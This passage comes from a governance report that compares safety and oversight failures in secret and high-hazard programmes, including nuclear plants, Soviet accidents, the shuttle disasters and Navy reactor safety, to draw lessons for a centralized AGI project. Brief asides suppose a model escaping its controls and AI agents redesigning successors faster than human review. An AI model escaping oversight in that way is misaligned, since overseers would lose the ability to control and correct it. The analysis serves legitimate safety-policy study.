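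The reforms that followed included sprinklers throughout, fire barriers and sealed containers for plutonium. Campbell credits the fire with changes across the American nuclear industry that brought its fire losses far below those of ordinary factories. Publicity, the fire's cost of about $26 million and the months-long interruption to weapons production all contributed to these changes.

### Neighbours who were not warned

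During the 1969 fire, nobody called the local authorities or set up roadblocks outside the plant. The official in charge of emergency planning told investigators that the plant didn't need plans for damage beyond its fence, because serious contamination there was impossible. In two Soviet accidents, the wind carried dangerous material to people living nearby.

The first accident happened at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant in the Urals, 18 days after the 1957 fire. The cooling system failed on a tank holding 70 to 80 tonnes of liquid radioactive waste, and *The 1957 Kyshtym disaster* (Naseer, 2023) reports that the plant left the system unrepaired for a considerable time. The water boiled away and the dry salts exploded with the force of at least 70 tonnes of TNT. About a tenth of the radioactivity drifted beyond the site, over an area where some 270,000 people lived.

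Officials moved 1,100 people out of the three nearest villages within two weeks of the explosion, 2,280 more after about eight months, and another 8,300 between 11 and 22 months after it. They did not tell the first evacuees why they had to leave. People who stayed kept using closed pastures, partly because nobody had told them the land was contaminated. Residents who waited up to 250 days for evacuation from villages 35 to 55 kilometres away received an estimated 50 to 270 milligrays of external radiation, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*. An abdominal CT scan delivers about 10 milligrays. Naseer cites an estimate of 49 to 55 excess deaths.

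Some of the delay had causes other than secrecy. The region had one suitable laboratory, the first map of the contamination took three months, and officials had no agreed limits for radioactivity in food until the following May. An open government would have had the same shortages, but it could have warned people which fields to avoid and asked other countries for help. The plant's routine waste may have done as much harm as its accident. Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023), in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*, report that the plant poured liquid waste into the Techa River from 1949 to 1959, exposing more than 30,000 villagers.

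The Soviet government first admitted to the explosion in June 1989, nearly 32 years later. The state news agency, Tass, said officials had kept quiet because the plant was military, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. The CIA had also learned of the accident but did not make it public, according to EBSCO's *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste explosion*. When the exiled Soviet biochemist Zhores Medvedev described it in the 1970s, American nuclear scientists dismissed his account. Soviet files later showed that Medvedev had been much closer to the truth than his critics, according to Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019). Other countries also stored hot liquid waste from plutonium production in tanks, so their engineers lacked a relevant warning for about two decades.

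The second accident took place in April 1979 at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines blew anthrax spores over the neighbourhood for several hours. At least 68 people died. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) report in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* that workers had already complained about airborne spores, clogged filters and neglected maintenance. Senior officers heard about the accident, but city officials did not. The KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

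Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that doctors might have saved more lives if the military had told them what they were treating. Inhaled anthrax usually kills within days unless patients promptly receive the right antibiotics, but some people in Sverdlovsk fell ill as late as 43 days after exposure, which left time to warn them. The authorities eventually distributed antibiotics and vaccine, so it is unclear how many deaths the secrecy caused. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, told PBS Frontline that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city centre.

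### Denial and the power to stop

Soviet officials said that the victims of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk had eaten contaminated meat. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how officials maintained this story for 13 years. American intelligence agencies rejected it, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, came to find it plausible and told the US Senate so in 1989. Meselson was an independent expert, but he had no access to the city until 1992 and could not tell from outside that the story concealed an accident. After two visits, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues showed in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, evidence that the anthrax had escaped from there.

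The secrecy may have deceived Soviet leaders too. Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and he admitted the accident in 1992 as president of Russia. He said he had taken the matter to the head of the KGB, who then asked the defence minister to scrap the production facilities. Yeltsin believed this had been done, but the work moved elsewhere. A new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could make an estimated 300 tonnes of anthrax in 220 days, using a strain three times as lethal. Yeltsin also said that, even after he became president, some of his own experts did everything they could to keep the truth from him.

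This is one politician's account, and other Soviet leaders may have known and approved. In 1998 a senior Russian general was still denying that the laboratory had caused the outbreak. If Yeltsin was right, an order to stop had little effect because the people who gave it could not check whether anyone obeyed. The head of a secret AGI project who ordered a pause could face the same problem.

Companies and civilian laboratories hide accidents as well. Dhawan and colleagues examined seven well-studied cases in which a laboratory or vaccine had probably started an outbreak, and found delays and misinformation in civilian cases. In the 1950s, polio vaccine from the American company Wyeth caused 37 cases of polio, but the report on them stayed confidential. Vaccine from another firm, Cutter Laboratories, paralysed 164 people in 1955. In that case officials could connect the illnesses with the product,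 and it was off the market within about two weeks of its release.

### What secrecy protected

Secrecy also has a safety purpose, keeping dangerous designs from spreading. It served this purpose poorly when the Manhattan Project faced its most capable opponent, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, separately gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test bomb, in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Wellerstein observes that secrecy kept Congress and the public out but not Stalin. Germany and Japan did remain ignorant, but mainly because they had few working spies in America and missed several prominent leaks.

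The spies' success is also an argument for better secrecy. If stolen designs saved Soviet scientists a year or two, guarding them properly would have delayed the Soviet bomb by about as long. Weaker countries without spies at Los Alamos had to work out much more for themselves, though shortages of money, uranium and factories also held them back. About 80% of the Manhattan Project's spending went on the sites that made bomb fuel and only 4% on Los Alamos, so a country with the blueprints would still have had most of the work to do. A thief who copied a model's weights would have much less left to do, so the case for protecting weights is stronger than it was for bomb designs.

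Secrecy can also create false confidence. Because so few people had thought about the postwar years, American officials entered them believing that there was a single atomic "secret" and that their monopoly would last. Both beliefs were false and harmed their planning.

Most of the harm that secrecy did to safety in these accidents came from hiding hazards rather than designs. People near Mayak needed to know which fields were contaminated, and doctors in Sverdlovsk needed to know which disease they were treating, but neither group needed weapon designs. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy released details of both Rocky Flats fires, and Albright and O'Neill saw no damage to national security. A government could therefore keep an AGI project's weights and methods secret while reporting its accidents to outsiders. Sometimes it would be hard to report an accident without revealing methods,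 since a rival might learn something about building a model from a full account of how it had escaped its controls. Rocky Flats had a milder version of this problem, because announcing the plutonium release would have confirmed what the plant made.

### Which cases come to light

Historians can study only the secret programmes that somebody has exposed, and exposure tends to come late. The public did not begin to learn about the 1957 release at Rocky Flats for 13 years, the writer Kristen Iversen says in an interview reprinted in Nukewatch's *A September 11th Catastrophe You've Probably Never Heard About*. The Soviet admissions about Sverdlovsk and Mayak took 13 and 32 years, and came only when the Communist system was opening up or had already collapsed. Any count of accidents in recent secret programmes is therefore probably too low. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure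 events from 1975-2016*, Sverdlovsk is the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme since 1975, but there were almost certainly others.

The missing cases could also favour secrecy. A programme that quietly repaired a dangerous tank would leave no disaster to investigate. A government that gave up on a bomb because it could not obtain the designs would also leave little trace. Nobody knows how many such successes there were, so the known cases cannot show how often secret programmes fail.

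At Rocky Flats, ChemRisk had a rare chance to check how much remained hidden. It searched the plant's classified and open records, including a database of about 1,767 accidents, and found no major release that officials had not already reported to the authorities or the public. People inside the government had known about many of the accidents all along, because reporting them to the AEC had always been compulsory. The wider state study concluded that the plant had caused little harm to nearby residents' health. RAC's *Rocky Flats Historical Public Exposures Project*, which covers the later stage of that study, traces their exposure mainly to routine operations, the 1957 fire and soil contaminated by leaking drums. It does not include the 1969 fire, which came closest to disaster, among these main sources.

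The political system around a secret programme also seems to affect how long it can conceal a release. Rocky Flats and Mayak both released radioactive material in the same month of 1957 and hid it. But in Colorado, soon after a second fire at Rocky Flats, two scientists outside the programme could collect soil, publish their findings and force an admission. Nobody near Mayak could safely do the same, and the Soviet government stayed silent for another two decades.

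## Accident inquiries and safety culture

NASA, a civilian agency, flew the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia in full public view, so secrecy cannot explain their loss in 1986 and 2003. Each accident killed seven astronauts. Official investigators questioned the managers and read their memos, so the decisions behind these accidents are far better documented than those at Rocky Flats or Mayak. In both cases, engineers raised a concern before the disaster but could not get managers to act on it. The inquiries are relevant to two of the five safety outcomes, severe accidents and the ability to slow down or stop. They contain nothing on theft, misuse or abuse of power.

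### Challenger and the O-rings

Morton Thiokol, a private company, built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. On 28 January 1986 the seals in one joint of the right booster failed, and escaping hot gas destroyed Challenger soon after launch.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, traced the fault back to 1977, when the joint opened under pressure in a test although its designers had expected it to close. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. At Marshall, the engineer Leon Ray called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", and his branch chief sent two memos objecting to it, the first warning of "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo.

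Hot gas first burned into a shuttle O-ring in flight in November 1981. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected erosion, but they kept flying and worked out how much they could tolerate. In 1984 their analysis put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches. A test had shown that an O-ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of about 5%. Later tests widened that margin. Then, on a flight in April 1985, gas burned 0.171 inches into a seal at a booster's nozzle, where engineers had predicted 0.070 at most. Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", a formal bar on flying until managers agree that a problem is under control. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the constraint for six launches in a row.

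Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, compared these decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe landing became a reason to relax the standard a little further. A run of successes is weak evidence of safety. If every flight had a one in 25 chance of disaster, there would still be a 38% chance that the first 24 all succeeded.

The day before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at liftoff. On the coldest earlier flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and more gas had leaked past them than on any other flight. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly, and recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F. But they could not prove the danger. Gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and the managers compared only the flights with damage, which showed no link between temperature and damage.

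The commission also counted the flights without damage. It found O-ring damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence because the commission chose the cutoff between warm and cold after seeing the results, but anyone at NASA or Thiokol could have made the same comparison before the launch.

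During the conference call, George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Hardy also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by holding its position. Its managers left the call for half an hour, and one of them told the vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and later testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". The launch director and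 three other senior officials never heard about the engineers' objections.

Nobody invited a safety officer to the teleconference held the night before Challenger's launch. The Rogers Commission found that NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. In 1983, NASA stopped requiring its centres to report most flight safety problems to the shuttle's programme manager.

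### Rule-breaking or conformity

According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall's official history, the commission blamed individual managers for failing to tell their superiors that the joints were dangerous, which they knew or should have known. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed. *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations* (Matthews, McConnell and DiNunno, 2004) quotes her conclusion that the cause was conformity, not calculating managers who broke the rules. Each time engineers found damage, they analysed it, found a safety margin and recorded the risk as acceptable, so slightly worse damage looked ordinary the next time. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) also cites her term *structural secrecy* for the poor communication between layers of the agency.

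Mulloy's testimony fits this account. He said he did not tell the programme manager about the argument with Thiokol because it broke no launch rule and his own level of management had settled it. But conformity does not explain everything, because NASA's rules required project offices to report launch constraints to the next level up, and the managers above Marshall never heard about this one.

In an AGI project, honest managers and strict penalties could prevent a disaster caused by rule-breaking. But if Vaughan is right, even honest and competent staff will gradually accept more risk, because they judge each new warning sign against the last one they survived. Someone who is not responsible for the schedule would then have to set the limit on acceptable risk in advance and enforce it.

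### Columbia and the foam

During Columbia's launch in January 2003, insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck a wing. When the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years. Matthews and colleagues count 111 successful landings that had reinforced managers' belief that the strikes were harmless.

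The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how managers classed foam strikes as a maintenance problem long before anyone had analysed the one that hit Columbia, although launch videos showed it was unlike any earlier strike. Engineers assessing the debris asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the danger without the pictures that might have shown it. People who doubted the shuttle's safety had faced the same burden of proof on the eve of Challenger's launch. Managers later told the board that they could not have done anything about the damage anyway, but they had never studied the question.

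They were also short of time and money. The schedule for building the International Space Station put pressure on the shuttle program. Board member John Logsdon told PBS that NASA had cut both the shuttle's budget and its workforce by 40% during the 1990s. In 2000 the agency proposed safety upgrades to keep the shuttle flying until 2012, then rejected or deferred nearly all of them.

After the Challenger accident, NASA created a headquarters safety office in July 1986, whose successor signed the certificate for each flight. But the Rogers Commission had asked for an office with direct authority and independence from the programmes, and NASA gave the new office neither. The General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, criticized the arrangement in 1990, and a NASA-appointed team criticized it again in 1999. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three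 "keys" needed to approve a launch. In 2003 programmes were still buying safety work from the staff who were supposed to check them. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center in Houston advised the shuttle programme on safety and also ran the review that checked this safety work for headquarters.

Other changes after Challenger made things worse. Managers had learned to watch the engines and boosters, so foam seemed minor by comparison. Starting in 1996, NASA handed daily operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance, and cut its own mandatory inspections by more than half. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed". Vaughan largely wrote the chapter containing this conclusion, so it is not independent support for her theory of normalized deviance. But in 1990, six years before her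 book on Challenger, the auditors had already identified the problem of who paid the safety staff.

The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority, which would control the shuttle's technical requirements and every exception to them. Managers can overrule an ordinary safety office's advice, but under this plan they would need the authority's consent for any exception. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to Warwick.

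### Submarines and their reactors

The board took this idea largely from the US Navy. Naval Reactors, a program the Navy runs jointly with the Department of Energy, controls the reactors in American warships from research and design to disposal. By 2003 it had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That record rules out a high accident rate but not a moderate one. Even if the true rate were one accident in every 1,800 reactor-years, there would be a 5% chance of no accidents over that time.

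The US Navy's nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board, probably after seawater leaked into the engine room. The Navy's inquiry found that specifications for the reactor's systems were mandatory, but the builders treated those for the rest of the boat as goals. Two months after the sinking, the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme that sets strict requirements for every part whose failure could flood a submarine or stop it from surfacing. One group is responsible for the requirements, a second audits compliance, and the commanders and managers who carry out the work cannot waive any requirement on their own. A second submarine, USS Scorpion, sank in 1968 with 99 people on board, before it had received all the SUBSAFE upgrades. Between then and 2004, the Navy operated more than 100 nuclear submarines without losing another.

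The board compared the Navy's practices with NASA's:

| | Shuttle programme, 2003 | Navy programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions to safety rules | Fairly easy to get, within a programme that controlled both engineering and safety | Need approval from a separate technical authority |
| Money for safety | Came from the programmes under review | Relatively immune to budget pressure, under SUBSAFE |
| Dissent | Struggled to reach senior managers | Leaders invite it, and must look for flaws themselves if nobody objects |
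| Technical advice | Often slide presentations | Formal written reports after peer review |
| Lessons from accidents | Informal | Regular training, including a seminar on Challenger for over 5,000 nuclear staff |

The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, and about 80% of the headquarters staff are scientists and engineers. Much of the programme's technology is classified, so the secrecy that did such harm at Rocky Flats does not always make a programme unsafe.

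It is hard to know which of these practices matter, because the board chose the Navy's programmes for their good records, and some organizations with the same practices may have failed. The Navy's own history is better evidence. The service lost two submarines in five years and then none in the next 36, with the same owner throughout. SUBSAFE was the most obvious change, although submarines and their crews' training also improved.

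Other agencies have found the Navy hard to copy. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA had begun an exchange with the Navy to compare safety methods, so it had a model to follow. Matthews and colleagues wrote their study for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees safety at the nuclear weapons sites. They found that the Department of Energy, which helps run Naval Reactors, did not apply Naval Reactors' methods to those sites. Most of the department's senior headquarters leaders stayed for about two years, some of its local managers had no technical background, and it was planning to give its contractors more responsibility for checking their own safety.

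A central AGI project could adopt some of the Navy's practices on its first day, such as appointing its safety chief for eight years, paying safety staff from a separate budget and requiring written answers to objections. The Navy's safety rules would be harder to copy, because Naval Reactors enforces limits that engineers have tested over decades on many similar machines, and nobody has comparable limits for an AI that may be more capable than any before it.

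### Are accidents normal?

Researchers disagree about whether good management can prevent disasters. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems accidents are "normal", meaning that they are rare but will happen eventually, however carefully people work. These systems are *interactively complex*, so their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot recognize. They are also *tightly coupled*, so one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in. Thresher's crew faced both problems. They had to deal with a leak, a reactor shutdown that left them without main propulsion, and a system for emptying the ballast tanks that was too weak to bring the boat up.

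A group at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a more hopeful view after observing work on aircraft carriers, in nuclear power plants and in air traffic control. These *high-reliability organizations* ran dangerous technology with fewer accidents than the industrial average. The researchers credited backup systems, constant learning, a culture that valued safety, and a willingness to let people on the spot make decisions in an emergency. Perrow's supporters doubt the value of backups in particular, because each one adds complexity and may fail in a new way.

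The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). It was a hard test for Perrow's theory, since the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to prevent an accident. Sagan found a series of close calls and sided mainly with Perrow. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland near the early-warning radar station at Thule. Its mission was to watch the station, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken radio link. If a bomb had gone off, commanders could have mistaken the accident for an attack, which the mission was meant to prevent.

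No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, so believers in high reliability can take the same close calls as proof that the safeguards worked. The dispute is hard to settle because both theories are hard to refute. Perrow's theory gives no date by which an accident must happen, so a clean record cannot refute it. After any disaster, the other school can say that the organization was not a high-reliability one. The Columbia board thought that neither theory fully explained the accident. It used high-reliability theory to describe the culture NASA needed, and Perrow's to warn that extra layers of protection can backfire. Matthews and colleagues point out that both schools consider strong safety systems and active managers necessary, though not always sufficient.

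If Perrow is right, the speed of AI development matters more than who owns it. A laboratory whose AI agents redesign their successors faster than people can review the changes would be tightly coupled whoever owned it. Merging several such laboratories would leave fewer places for an accident to start, but the merged project would be larger and more complicated than any of them.

### Starliner

Boeing built and owned the Starliner capsule, and NASA decided whether to fly it. NASA wanted two private companies to carry its astronauts, and SpaceX was already doing so. Starliner launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024 for a test planned to last 8 to 14 days. Thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station, and the capsule lost some of its ability to manoeuvre. The flight lasted 93 days, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA,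 Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). The capsule came back empty, and SpaceX later brought the two astronauts home.

In February 2026 NASA published a 311-page investigation and classed the Starliner flight as a "Type A" mishap. Challenger and Columbia are in the same category, although nobody on Starliner was hurt (Astronomy, *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, 2026). The investigators blamed faulty hardware, gaps in testing, leadership and culture. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, held the agency responsible as well as Boeing, its contractor. "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space," he said in a statement reprinted in NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026). He wrote in a letter to staff that the most troubling failure was "decision-making and leadership", not hardware (quoted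 in the news report *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap, says agency made mistakes*).

Isaacman also said that NASA's aim of keeping two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, according to Particle.news' *NASA Releases Starliner Test Findings, Declares Type A Mishap*. This complicates the case for several developers. The second provider gave NASA another way to bring its astronauts home, but the wish to preserve competition seems to have made officials too tolerant of the weaker provider. A government that relied on two AI companies to keep each other in check might likewise hesitate to shut down the one falling behind on safety.

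### Ownership or internal organization

The Navy, NASA and the Department of Energy's weapons sites were all part of the federal government, yet their safety practices differed greatly. Between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, NASA handed most of the shuttle's daily operations to a private contractor, but the safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money both before and after that change. Internal organization therefore explains these results better than ownership does.

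Private operators have also missed obvious warnings. In 2002 inspectors at Davis-Besse, a commercial nuclear plant in Ohio, found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. Until then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had rated the plant the top performer in its region, although rust particles had been clogging its air coolers. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the operator appeared to value production over safety, and that the regulator's performance indicators had shown no sign of trouble. Neither the profit motive nor the outside regulator prevented the damage.

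Rocket failure rates also suggest that independent checks matter. The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre, verifies launches for the US Air Force and has no schedule or budget of its own to protect. The Columbia board reported that 2.9% of the expendable rockets launched under this system failed, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The Air Force may have bought better rockets or flown more proven designs, so the checks probably do not explain the whole gap.

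Ownership still affects which kind of organization survives. Thiokol's managers gave way to NASA, a customer they could not risk offending, and a laboratory that sold only to the government would be in the same position. NASA did not create a truly independent safety office in the 17 years between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, even though a presidential commission and later reviewers had told it to. The Navy, by contrast, reformed within two months of losing the submarine Thresher. A centralized AGI project could follow either NASA's example or the Navy's, but one that a government had founded to beat a rival would face the shuttle program's pressures from the start, with a political sponsor and a deadline to meet. Before its first deadline, it would need a safety authority with its own money and staff and the power to refuse a training run.

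## Audits of programmes that oversaw themselves

Even a safety authority with its own budget and the power to refuse can come to serve the project it oversees, a problem known as capture. The American nuclear weapons complex shows how this can happen inside a secret state programme. For decades a single agency owned the plants, wrote their safety rules and judged compliance. The audits, hearings and reports on this arrangement mostly concern severe accidents and the ability to slow down or stop, though some recent rule changes are also relevant to theft.

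### How capture happens

Capturing an overseer rarely requires bribery. When an agency both promotes and regulates a technology, every safety demand it makes hinders its job of getting plants built. An overseer with few experts of its own has to rely on the builder's. Contractors paid by output lose money when they stop to fix a hazard, so they have a reason to withhold bad news. When a programme outlives its purpose, the people whose jobs depend on it have a strong reason to find it a new purpose.

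Legislators may also shield a plant that employs their voters. At its peak, the weapons complex had 16 major sites and many smaller ones across about a dozen states (Offenhauer, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2009). But people who live near a plant also bear its risks. Patricia Schroeder, who requested the most critical early audit, represented Denver, near Rocky Flats. Ron Wyden, who wanted an independent agency to oversee the plants, represented Portland, Oregon, downstream of the Hanford reactors.

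### The Atomic Energy Commission

Soon after the AEC took over the bomb programme in 1947, it asked a panel of mainly outside experts to survey safety. According to *Ideas for Improving the Department of Energy's Safety Management of Nuclear Facilities* (DiNunno, 2001), the panel found that the AEC had inherited an excellent safety record, although nobody could yet measure injuries that take years to appear. The panel also warned that the AEC's waste disposal methods would cause very grave problems in the long term. The commissioners were not convinced and made only small changes.

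In 1954 Congress extended the AEC's work to civilian nuclear power, so the commission both helped companies develop reactors and decided whether those reactors were safe. A small regulatory staff judged the first proposals case by case, relying on experts who had mostly trained in the weapons and naval programmes. From 1961 a director of regulation developed formal licensing rules for civilian reactors, but the weapons plants never had to apply for a licence.

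Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulating civilian reactors, while the weapons plants went to a separate energy agency and then, in 1977, to the new Department of Energy. The reform therefore separated promotion from regulation only for civilian nuclear power. It may have weakened oversight of the weapons plants, because the AEC's safety group had reported directly to its general manager, while the Energy Department placed most of its safety staff several levels lower.

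### The audits of the 1980s

Private contractors ran the weapons plants, and the law exempted them from regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the federal workplace safety agency. In 1981 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined how well the Energy Department oversaw them. GAO's *Better Oversight Needed For Safety And Health Activities At DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1982) reports the findings and the department's objections.

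| GAO's question | Answer | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Does the department ensure safe working conditions? | No | It handled complaints and violations poorly and had no system for concentrating on the worst hazards |
| Does it make sure its sites are ready for a nuclear accident? | No | It gave little guidance and did not know how well prepared they were |
| What does it do to bring older plants up to current standards? | Very little, if anything | Safety reviews had low priority, and some missed hazards |
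| How does it know that reports of radioactive releases are accurate? | It has little assurance | It relied heavily on its contractors' data |

GAO thought the underlying problem was organizational. At some sites, safety staff reported to the officials directly responsible for production. At headquarters, the safety division could not issue rules affecting the programmes without the agreement of the offices that ran them, and disputes had delayed some advisory safety orders for up to four years.

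The department replied that GAO had undervalued its excellent safety record. GAO agreed that the department's record on injuries and radiation exposure was as good as or better than that of most industries. But GAO argued that a nuclear operator can go years without a serious accident and still have a poor safety programme, citing the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That example does less to support GAO's case for independent regulation, because Three Mile Island was a commercial plant already regulated by the independent NRC.

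The good safety record still matters, since these workers handled plutonium and explosives. But it mostly reflects injuries that appear quickly, not the slower harm from leaking waste.

At Schroeder's request, GAO did not show the department a draft of the audit, but it did discuss the facts with officials. It changed none of its conclusions after reading the department's objections. The department's own study of its reactors, done after the Three Mile Island accident, also found many deficiencies.

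A House panel heard similar evidence in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Workers' Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*. Workers testified that contractors' managers had rejected precautions because of production quotas and delivery schedules. Wyden said that contractors' fees often rewarded output over safety. Investigators found that some safety inspectors had failed their certification tests and falsified their credentials. At the Savannah River site in South Carolina, managers had installed sprinklers in a plant making tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons, without connecting them to a water supply.

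The department had no other plant like it, and one of its officials testified that a major problem there could eventually endanger the nuclear deterrent. The missing water supply therefore threatened production as well as safety. A manager with a quota to meet this month may neglect a fire risk even when a fire would stop production for years.

GAO's *DOE's Management and Oversight of the Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1990) warned that fixing the complex's safety and environmental problems could cost $155 billion. That figure covers ageing plants, contaminated soil and groundwater, and waste disposal. Weak oversight can't account for all of it, since any bomb programme produces waste and all factories wear out. But the AEC's panel had warned about the waste four decades earlier, when dealing with it would probably have been cheaper.

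GAO also found that, after nine years of criticism, the department still had no strategy for correcting its emphasis on production, its inadequate oversight and its shortage of qualified staff. Lawsuits achieved more on the environment. The department at first claimed that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it from new environmental laws, but DiNunno describes how court actions gave the Environmental Protection Agency and the states a legal right to inspect its sites. This was a gain, even though regulators may fine public bodies less often than companies.

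### A board that can advise but not order

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent agency within the executive branch. Offenhauer's history, which the Library of Congress prepared under an agreement with the board, describes it as a compromise. The Chernobyl disaster and revelations about the weapons plants had alarmed the public, but some policymakers feared that full regulation would delay weapons production enough to amount to "unilateral disarmament".

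The president nominates the board's five members, who must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party. The board can investigate, hold hearings, issue subpoenas and require reports from the Energy Department. Its strongest tool is the formal recommendation, which it publishes for comment. The secretary of energy must reply to each recommendation in writing and produce a plan for carrying out any that he or she accepts. The board also reports to Congress every year on unresolved problems.

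The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board cannot license a plant, fine a contractor or order work to stop. The secretary of energy can reject any of its recommendations. The law, as quoted in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), still describes the secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the plants.

For the board's first 20 years, secretaries accepted every formal recommendation it made, which is good evidence that expertise and publicity can influence a government operator without the threat of punishment. But the board may also have avoided recommending things it expected a secretary to refuse, and accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out. The department later rejected a 2019 recommendation about the tritium facilities at Savannah River, and in 2026 it was overdue on work it had promised in response to a 2020 recommendation.

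Congress had limited the board's powers partly to protect weapons production. That production ended in 1992, and policymakers reconsidered the arrangement between 1995 and 2000, but the board never gained enforcement powers.

### The board in 2025 and 2026

By September 2025 the board had about 110 staff to oversee roughly 100 facilities at 10 sites, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. It had largely recovered from infighting among its members, which reviewers in 2018 had blamed for poor morale and for doubts about whether the board could do its job. It had carried out 36 of the 41 management reforms that GAO and other reviewers had recommended.

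Empty seats were a bigger problem. The board needs three members for a quorum, but *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that it had only two from January 2025 and one from that October. The Spokesman-Review warned in October 2025 that after a year without a quorum, the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations. Its staff could still give advice, but the secretary would not have to answer it in the same way. The White House had not nominated enough members, and Congress had made vacancies more likely with a fiscal year 2020 law that stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired.

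The DNFSB's access to information also deteriorated. In July 2025 the board told Congress that the department had denied none of its written requests in the previous six months. In January 2026 it reported delays but still no formal denials. By July, the DNFSB (2026) was reporting eight explicit denials and access problems it called "the most significant in its history".

Some of these denials followed a memorandum that two senior officials, James McConnell and Greg Sosson, sent to the department's field managers in March 2026. They wrote that the board only advises, that its authority covers defence nuclear facilities and rules already in force, and that it should not see draft rules. They told managers who doubted whether a request was within the board's authority to send it to headquarters before providing anything.

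The DNFSB (2026) replied in April that the law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. The secretary may refuse access only to a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the information for their work. The department made similar claims in 2018, and Congress responded by strengthening the board's right to information. The legal text the board quotes supports it on draft rules and on who decides what it needs. The department is right that the board cannot direct operations and has no authority over some buildings at weapons sites.

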